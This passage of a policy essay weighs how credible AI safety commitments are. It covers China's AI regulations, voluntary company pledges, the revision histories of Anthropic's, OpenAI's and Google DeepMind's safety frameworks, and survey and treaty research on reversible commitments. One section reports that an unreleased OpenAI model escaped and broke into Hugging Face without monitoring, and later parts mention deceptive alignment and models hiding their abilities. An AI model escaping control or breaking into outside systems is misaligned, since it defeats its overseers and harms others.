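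A general AI law would rank above all the ministries' rules, but China seems to have become less interested in one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included preparing a draft for the legislature. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, June 2026) still described a system of narrow rules on specific problems rather than a comprehensive law like the EU's. Chinese officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible".

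### How strictly China has applied its rules

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that for four years China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world. He counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important is the 2023 rule on generative AI, which requires companies to test a model before the public can use it by asking it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subverting state power or age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Companies must screen their training data in a similar way.

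These requirements slowed Chinese developers when they were already well behind their American rivals. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

The ministries do not appear to have withdrawn any of the main AI rules. They made their clearest concessions before the 2023 measures took effect. The April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned material. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline. It also exempted models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it.

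Enforcement has since become easier for companies. Sheehan attributes this to regulators' experience, saying that in 2022 they had only a crude understanding of the algorithms they were supposed to supervise, but years of meetings with companies taught them what to ask for. This is plausible, though a foreign observer would see much the same thing if regulators had simply become less demanding. The 90 percent pass mark comes from a technical standard, so officials could lower it without amending the measures.

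China can also drop an unpopular rule quickly. In December 2023 its gaming regulator published draft limits on spending in online games. Tencent and NetEase, the two largest game companies, lost tens of billions of dollars in market value within a day, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month.

China's leadership probably kept the generative AI measures because it wants what they do. According to Sheehan, they were mainly meant to stop AI models from producing content that violates the country's controls on information. The Communist Party has cared about those controls for decades. In Shepsle's terms, the measures have motivational credibility, because they depend on the government wanting to keep them and nothing forces it to. They have also become easier to keep, because companies have built testing teams and regulators have learned how to run the system.

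### One-party rule and changes of mind

No court or opposition party could stop China's leaders from abandoning the measures, but they may not want to, so their power to do so is weak evidence that they will. Foreign analysts often dismiss Chinese regulations as meaningless pieces of paper because Xi Jinping and the Party can disregard their own rules whenever they like, a view Sheehan calls a trap.

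The Carnegie Endowment adds that China's rules grew out of a long process involving mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. These people have put years into the system, though none of them has a veto. Each new regulation also reuses tools from earlier ones, so scrapping one measure would disrupt others.

The opposite view is that one-party rule makes commitments more durable, because no election can bring in a government with different aims. Biden's reporting rules ended when the presidency changed hands, and China has no comparable scheduled transfer of power. If governments' aims changed only through elections, a Chinese measure would be a better guide to future policy than an American executive order.

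But the same leaders can change their minds. In October 2022 Xi praised the "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and mass testing at the Party's national congress. In early December, after protests and with the economy suffering, the government abandoned most of it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has also swung between control and growth since 2017. Leaders tightened control when they felt confident about the country's technological and economic position, and loosened it when they felt behind.

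Even a small yearly chance of such a swing offsets much of the advantage of continuity. In the Chinese ministry's example, an American executive order had an 80 percent chance of surviving for a few years. If an American analyst thinks China's leaders have a 5 percent chance each year of turning against one of their own measures, that measure has an 81 percent chance of lasting four years, almost the same as the order.

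An American order is most at risk of reversal on a date that everyone knows in advance, whereas a Chinese measure is most at risk when the leadership thinks China is falling behind. That is also when a rival would most want assurance that China will not cut corners.

China's record on information control gives little guidance here, because the leadership has never had much reason to give up that aim. A rule against catastrophic risk might not have such steady support. China's binding measures barely cover weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, includes both risks but is not binding. An American analyst trying to judge whether Beijing fears a catastrophe therefore has strict, durable rules about other subjects and a relevant document that was easy to publish.

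### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. They meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect the commitments.

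*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. The researchers searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

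These figures measure disclosure more directly than compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Some low scorers, such as Salesforce and Palantir, were not mainly model developers, so the commitment on model weights barely applied to them. High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed, so some of its points may reflect what it would have done anyway.

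A foreign government, though, has to judge mostly by what companies disclose. It has roughly the same public documents as the researchers did, and it cannot be reassured by promises that companies fulfil without saying so. Wang and colleagues blame this problem partly on the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no mechanism for checking compliance.

The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

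Around the end of 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve developers that had published such a policy. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and they made up roughly three in five of the signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, was on the list. Their absence does not show that they had no safety policy, because Chinese companies had also made commitments separately. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep, so it does not show that a company kept the rest.

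### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. If it could not do so in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording PC Gamer quotes.

Anthropic changed the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. In the first revision, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that its next security standard stop sophisticated insiders,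 and it put that standard into effect the same month.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer studies took so long that stronger models were out before they ended.
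- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The company could not meet the highest requirements alone. One of them was protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had judged "currently not possible".

In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic moved its most demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Under an April 2026 revision, an independent trust that helps choose the company's directors must approve the outside experts who review these reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that the company did not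 lower any of its existing safeguards.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic did not violate the policy's terms, which had always allowed for revision. But the critics have a point, because the change made the policy less valuable as a signal. Pausing while rivals continued would have been very expensive, much more so than publishing reports, so a company indifferent to the danger would have been reluctant to promise a pause.

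The record on the nonbinding goals is reasonably good so far. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. However, a company can choose goals it expects to reach, and Anthropic had written that it was moderately confident about this one.

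### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under the first version, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions, and might release one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model.

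The first of these changes was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. The provision about rivals did loosen OpenAI's standards, because it tied them to those of its least careful competitor.

The revision also ended OpenAI's tests of how persuasive its models are. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium risk in that category, the highest level at which the old framework allowed a release. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. It also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks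 that matter most.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules. It had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had just escaped and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and paused some other training for about two weeks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also required a new monitoring system for training its most capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computing power. The system had not been running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

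On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the critical threshold, the first to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. The voluntary framework therefore affected how OpenAI handled a valuable product, but outsiders still had trouble seeing who was applying it. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

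Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its Frontier Safety Framework since first publishing it in May 2024. The second version, in February 2025, added measures against "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion. The April 2026 version starts tracking some risks before they become critical. It also requires better protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

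| Company | Strengthened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Regular risk reports and outside review (2026) | Testing interval (2024), protection against insiders (2025), promise to pause (2026) |
| **OpenAI** | Tests for self-copying and concealment (2025), monitoring of training (2026) | Tests of persuasion and the limit on releases (2025) |
| **Google DeepMind** | Deceptive alignment and manipulation (2025), earlier tracking and better security (2026) | No clear case |

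Google DeepMind's record looks the best, but the company had less to retract because its framework has been more a description of how it aims to manage risks than a promise to stop. Anthropic had the most to retract because it promised the most. Counting only retractions would therefore favor companies that promise little.

### Promises that have not yet cost anything

A conditional promise is easy to keep until its condition is met, because it demands little before then. Anthropic wrote openly that it was restructuring its policy before its models reached the higher levels. OpenAI began its latest rewrite when a model was reaching the top of its scale. The EU likewise postponed its high-risk duties before any of them applied.

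A foreign government should therefore give more weight to the costs a company has already incurred. OpenAI's extra computing power is an installment cost, and the weeks of lost training are a sunk cost. Both are better evidence of concern than anything in the 2023 framework. But both came after an embarrassing break-in, and a company worried only about lawsuits and regulators might have done much the same.

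A company's stated reasons for retracting a pledge are also evidence, if they are specific enough to check. Anthropic said it could not keep its strictest promises alone, which implies that it would accept them if its competitors had to as well. In November 2026 its chief executive proposed such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The proposal fits Anthropic's explanation but does not prove it, because a company can also favour a law that would burden its competitors more.

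### What company promises reveal about a government

CSET warns that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. In 2025, American developers kept publishing safety frameworks while the Trump administration was removing safety rules. A Chinese official would have overestimated Washington's concern about safety by judging it from Anthropic's policy, and underestimated American developers' concern by judging it from the president's speeches.

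Pledges that a government organises are slightly better evidence of its motives. The White House spent some effort on the 2023 commitments, but it risked very little, and an unconcerned government might have wanted the publicity. Suppose the Chinese ministry thinks a concerned American government would have arranged such pledges 90 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 70 percent of the time. If the ministry initially saw a 50 percent chance that the American government was concerned, the pledges should raise that estimate only to 56 percent.

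Company policies are more useful for predicting what a country's developers will do, because a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But these predictions also depend on competition. Anthropic's revision suggests that a promise to hold back will weaken as rivals catch up. Some of those rivals are Chinese, so Beijing's regulation of its own companies could affect how long American promises last.

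### Laws that require companies to follow their policies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now turn parts of these policies into legal duties. Other American states may be converging on California's approach, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in December 2025.

Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when the company did so, but the law requires only a published justification for such a change, and Anthropic published a long one. The law does prevent a company from quietly ignoring a promise that is still on its website. It also covers large developers that would never have volunteered.

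Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, companies will be able to drop their most ambitious promises as easily as before. The law would protect only the minimum commitments, and a foreign government would have to read both a company's compliance document and its own safety framework to know which promises a court might enforce.

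A law of this kind is still stronger evidence of a government's concern than the pledges are. Suppose the ministry thinks a concerned government would pass one 60 percent of the time and an unconcerned government 20 percent of the time, since publishing a plan is not very burdensome. If the ministry first put the chance that the government is concerned at 50 percent, the law would raise it to 75 percent. But this calculation is for a federal law, and the American laws so far come from states. California's SB 53 affects most of the leading American developers and is good evidence of what the state's legislators fear, but it shows little about the federal government, where the president has ordered lawsuits against state AI laws.

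China could adopt a similar requirement by departmental measure within months. Its developers already submit test results to regulators before releasing a model, so adding tests for dangerous capabilities would not need a new system. None of the measures in force by early 2026 required developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. If Beijing added such a requirement, it would be easy to repeal, but it would address the danger American analysts care about, and they could check whether Chinese companies followed it.

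## Experiments and surveys on how observers judge commitments

Political scientists have used surveys, treaty records and the opinions of climate experts to study how foreign observers judge commitments. The main studies did not test whether people judge the same rule differently when it is a statute rather than an executive order, so their evidence on reversible commitments is mostly indirect.

### Costs now and costs later

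In December 2017, Quek tested the four types of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each respondent saw one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

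| Type of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tying hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that each type of cost can make a threat more credible when the cost is high, and that only reducible costs do so when the cost is low. This overstates the evidence for installment costs. A threat with high installment costs was more credible than one with low installment costs, but its advantage over a costless threat was not statistically significant (p = 0.147).

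This weak result matters for safety rules because much of their cost comes in later years. Respondents seem to have given future costs less weight even though they read that X "will pay" the installments and so had no particular reason to expect a default. A rule that the next government can repeal adds a risk of default that the experiment left out, so it would presumably impress observers even less.

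For every type except reducible costs, a low-cost signal did no better than a costless one. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, since respondents could see from the scale that X could have chosen a much costlier signal. Observers of AI policy often know, too, that a stronger commitment was possible. The American order of June 2026, for example, requested 30 days of early access to new models after a draft had reportedly requested 90.

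The experiment is good evidence that reducible costs help, but not that they work better than the other types. They show the steepest rise partly because they start from the lowest rating, and at the high level they score almost the same as tied hands. A costless threat is the same whichever type of cost the question describes, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone made more difference than a high sunk cost did.

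Respondents were also more trusting than the standard models predict. About 54 percent found the costless threat credible. In Quek's earlier experiments, in which people played a signalling game for money, a costless threat deterred 51 percent of recipients online and 56 percent in a laboratory. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as theory predicts, but recipients were no more likely to give way when they saw one.

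### Broken promises

A safety rule is meant to reassure, so promises are a better comparison for it than threats. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied promises of peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some also learned that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

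In Takei's experiment, learning that the country had broken an earlier commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points, while the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Takei kept the weapons build-up the same for all respondents, so the drop reflects the breach rather than the weapons. An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro found a drop of about 0.30 on a five-point scale for China, but in that study the country with a record of broken promises had also behaved more aggressively.

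Simple signalling models leave out whether the observer likes the sender, but Takei's respondents punished a rival more than an ally for similar conduct. If Chinese observers judge the United States the same way, repealing an American safety rule would damage US credibility more in Beijing than in London. This is an extrapolation, since all the respondents were American.

The results were weaker for Takei's other questions, such as whether respondents trusted the government or wanted to work with it. Only three of eight comparisons were statistically significant, and none showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan. People can evidently doubt a government's word and still want to deal with it, as Iran did in the 2015 nuclear agreement.

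Takei shows that breaking a promise damages a country's reputation, but leaves open whether fear of that damage makes the original promise more believable. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), a study with a survey of 1,404 Americans, points out that domestic penalties for breaking a promise cannot work as signals if people in the rival country do not recognise them.

It is also unclear whether leaders face these penalties. Takei cites a 2015 experiment in which Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but a later replication did not find the same effect. The replication supports Patell and Guest's doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

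### Doubts about the next government

Elections are the most predictable threat to an executive order. In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) used an October 2018 survey experiment with about 2,000 British adults to test whether foreigners worry about them. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither text. All three groups rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

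Reading about policy disagreement lowered respondents' support for future partnerships with the United States by about 0.2 points and made them 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the country would be a reliable future partner. It also reduced their trust in American leadership. It had no clear effect on their views of existing commitments, such as whether the United States would defend Britain. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect on any of the statements.

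This is roughly what a model with changes of government would predict, because an election can change what the country does if the parties want different policies, but need not if they merely hate each other. However, the effects were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Most people in the control group already thought that the United States no longer kept its commitments, so their opinions had limited room to fall.

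The result for existing commitments is weak evidence that foreign observers would trust an AI order. Britain's alliance with the United States had survived many changes of president by 2018, but a new order on AI has no such record. Foreign observers might see it as closer to the future partnerships that Myrick's respondents doubted.

In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick also reports a survey of 150 British members of Parliament. Those who read about American polarization were 10 percentage points more likely to be uncertain what American foreign policy would look like in a decade. Direct evidence from politicians is valuable, but with so few of them, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

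Research on nuclear guarantees shows a similar pattern. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested how American politics affects foreign confidence in US nuclear commitments and found little sign that stereotypes about the two parties mattered. But public polarization reduced trust in the United States whichever party held the White House or Congress, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*.

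Doubts about American politics do not necessarily change how a rival behaves. A survey experiment in China found no robust evidence that news of American polarization made people favour a more assertive foreign policy. Records of rival governments' actions after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol did not show greater hostility either. Neither result shows whether Chinese observers trusted American promises less.

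### After a country leaves a treaty

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, so it helps to look at what governments do after another government backs out of a commitment. Schmidt (2023) explains in *Damaged Relations* that scholars disagree about whether leaving a treaty harms later cooperation at all. A country might leave because its interests have changed, in which case cooperation would have declined anyway.

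To test this, Schmidt collected data on 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and identified 222 cases in which one country was the first to leave a treaty that still bound the others. Schmidt then compared the remaining members with similar countries that had never joined, counting how many other treaties each country ratified from among those the departing state already belonged to.

Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties than they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with 25 members, Schmidt estimates 339 ratifications instead of 368, or roughly one fewer per member. The decline generally began after the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already failing.

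Countries outside the treaty did not reduce their cooperation after an exit. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with a simple signalling model. Exits are public, so if an exit revealed that a country was unreliable, outsiders should have become more cautious too. Schmidt attributes the difference to members experiencing the breach themselves and being harmed by it. Members reduced their cooperation more when a major power left or when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects more than exits from environmental and human rights treaties did.

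The United States and the Soviet Union reacted differently when France withdrew from a NATO agreement in 1966. When President de Gaulle told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead ones in military cemeteries. The Soviet ambassador said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

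Some outside observers may stay calm when a government abandons a commitment because they expected it. When President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, expressed regret but noted that Trump had promised to do it. Observers who expect a reversal have little reason to change their opinion when it happens, so a foreign ministry that expected Trump to revoke Biden's AI order would have learned little from the revocation.

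Only nine of the 222 exits in Schmidt's data were from security treaties. The data also omit governments that stopped complying without formally leaving, much as a government might stop enforcing a safety statute without repealing it.

### The leader or the country

Cancelling a safety rule makes every later American safety rule less credible if observers come to distrust the country, and not only the president who cancelled it. Schmidt's results suggest that they distrust the country, because the damage from an exit was about the same whether or not the departing state later changed its leader. France was an exception, as its partners' cooperation returned to its earlier level by 1972, after de Gaulle had left office.

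In two survey experiments published in 2018, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found large effects for a country's reputation and moderate ones for a leader's. The leader's reputation mattered more when respondents thought the leader had more influence over the decision.

That last finding suggests that orders and statutes differ in more than how long they last. Observers may blame the president alone for cancelling an order, but see the repeal of a statute, which involves Congress, as the country's decision. Repealing a safety statute could therefore do more lasting harm to American credibility than cancelling an order. But Webley-Brown and Sukin's results imply that a country can lose trust because of how its politics works, even when no particular leader is to blame. Repeated reversals by order may have the same effect.

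### What experts look for in climate pledges

Climate policy is the closest parallel to national AI rules that other governments watch. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, and international law does not require it to meet that target. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 climate diplomats, scientists and policy experts how ambitious and credible they found the pledges of their own country and others.

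Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports that surveyed experts ranked Europe first for credibility, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India, with the United States and Brazil last. Victor blamed America's position on its "flaky federal policy", which had changed direction from Obama to Trump to Biden. Lumkowsky gave a simpler explanation, that the experts answered by 2020, under a Trump administration hostile to the agreement, and might have rated the country a little higher later. The survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

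China's high position is more informative, because a count of veto players would have made its pledge look weak. According to Inside Climate News, experts expected China and other non-democracies to comply because many had made less ambitious pledges and their governments could carry out policy more easily. The experts seem to have cared more about whether a government was likely to keep its pledge than about whether anyone could stop it from changing course.

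The statistical analysis found that the quality of a country's institutions explained credibility better than its exposure to climate damage or its dependence on fossil fuels. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* describes good institutions as ones that keep policy stable over the long term. Durability therefore matters to experts, but a country can apparently achieve it through steady politics and capable agencies as well as through law. Victor noted that European governments of almost any party care about climate change.

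The survey also found that experts considered the boldest pledges the most credible, although one might expect governments to promise the most when they don't intend to deliver. The same experts rated both boldness and credibility, so someone with a high opinion of a country may have scored it generously on both. Brookings acknowledges that experts can be overconfident and may flatter their own country, although the researchers promised them anonymity to limit this.

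Some analysts use legal form as a test of credibility. A framework from the London School of Economics lists eight factors that make a climate pledge credible, including a comprehensive basis in legislation, a record of keeping earlier commitments and no history of policy reversal. These are the factors one group of analysts thought observers should look for, and governments may judge pledges differently.

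Governments appear to expect scrutiny from abroad. In *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, Fransen and Meckling (2026) interviewed 40 policymakers and experts and found that international actors were the main audience for climate pledges. Some governments used a pledge to commit their successors, and others sometimes kept targets modest to protect their credibility. A government that worries about having to abandon an AI rule might likewise choose a milder one, and foreign observers could then mistake its caution for a lack of concern.

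### From the public to officials

Ordinary respondents may differ less than one would expect from the officials who assess AI rules. Quek cites a 2018 study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did. Myrick cites research by Joshua Kertzer, which found that elite and public opinion differ largely because of age, education and other demographic traits, and less because of expertise.

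This is reassuring for simple reactions, such as trusting a country less after it breaks its word. It is less helpful for reactions to a rule's legal form, which officials probably understand better than most of the public. Officials may therefore discount an easily reversed rule more than survey respondents would. They can also watch whether anyone enforces the rule, while respondents can only read a description of it.

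Small samples make it hard to test how officials judge foreign commitments. Takei calculated that detecting a small effect would take about 392 people per group. Researchers can recruit that many members of the public in a few days, but few governments have that many officials who follow foreign AI policy. Interviews are more practical, though officials may not want to reveal how they judge a rival.

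### From treaties to safety rules

A domestic safety rule is usually not a promise to anyone abroad. Congress would not be breaking a promise to China if it repealed a testing law, whereas China would be breaking a promise to other countries if it abandoned a commitment to peace. China would therefore have less reason to feel the resentment that Schmidt found among treaty members. In Schmidt's terms, it would be an outsider, and outsiders did not react.

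This would change if Beijing had tightened its own rules in response to the American law. It would then have accepted a burden in reliance on that law, much like the remaining members of a treaty. Schmidt's results suggest that its reaction to a repeal would be stronger and could spread to other subjects, such as trade. A repeal might therefore do little diplomatic damage while countries are only watching each other's rules, but considerably more once they have begun to match them.

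However, an observer who feels no anger or betrayal can still conclude that American safety rules tend not to last. The treaty data show only whether countries kept signing agreements with the departing state, which they might do for many reasons, not what they expected that state to do next.

### Foreign views of AI rules

The studies above did not cover AI, but commentary on AI offers some clues. Foreign analysts who dismiss Chinese AI regulations are discounting a reversible commitment, and Sheehan criticises them for discounting it too heavily. Chinese coverage of the EU's postponement, by contrast, contained little about Europe's sincerity.

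Foreign observers may also misjudge who is making a commitment. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers who think this way might read a company's broken pledge as evidence about the US government, even if the government had no part in it.

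These examples concern different audiences and different rules, and none isolates the effect of durability. A survey experiment could do so by describing one American testing requirement to Chinese respondents, as a statute for half of them and as an executive order for the rest. Respondents would need to say both how worried they think the American government is and whether they expect the requirement to be in force in five years. The models predict that those told it was a statute would think the government more worried and be more likely to expect the requirement to last. Quek's and Takei's results suggest that the wording, and how respondents already feel about the United States, could matter just as much.
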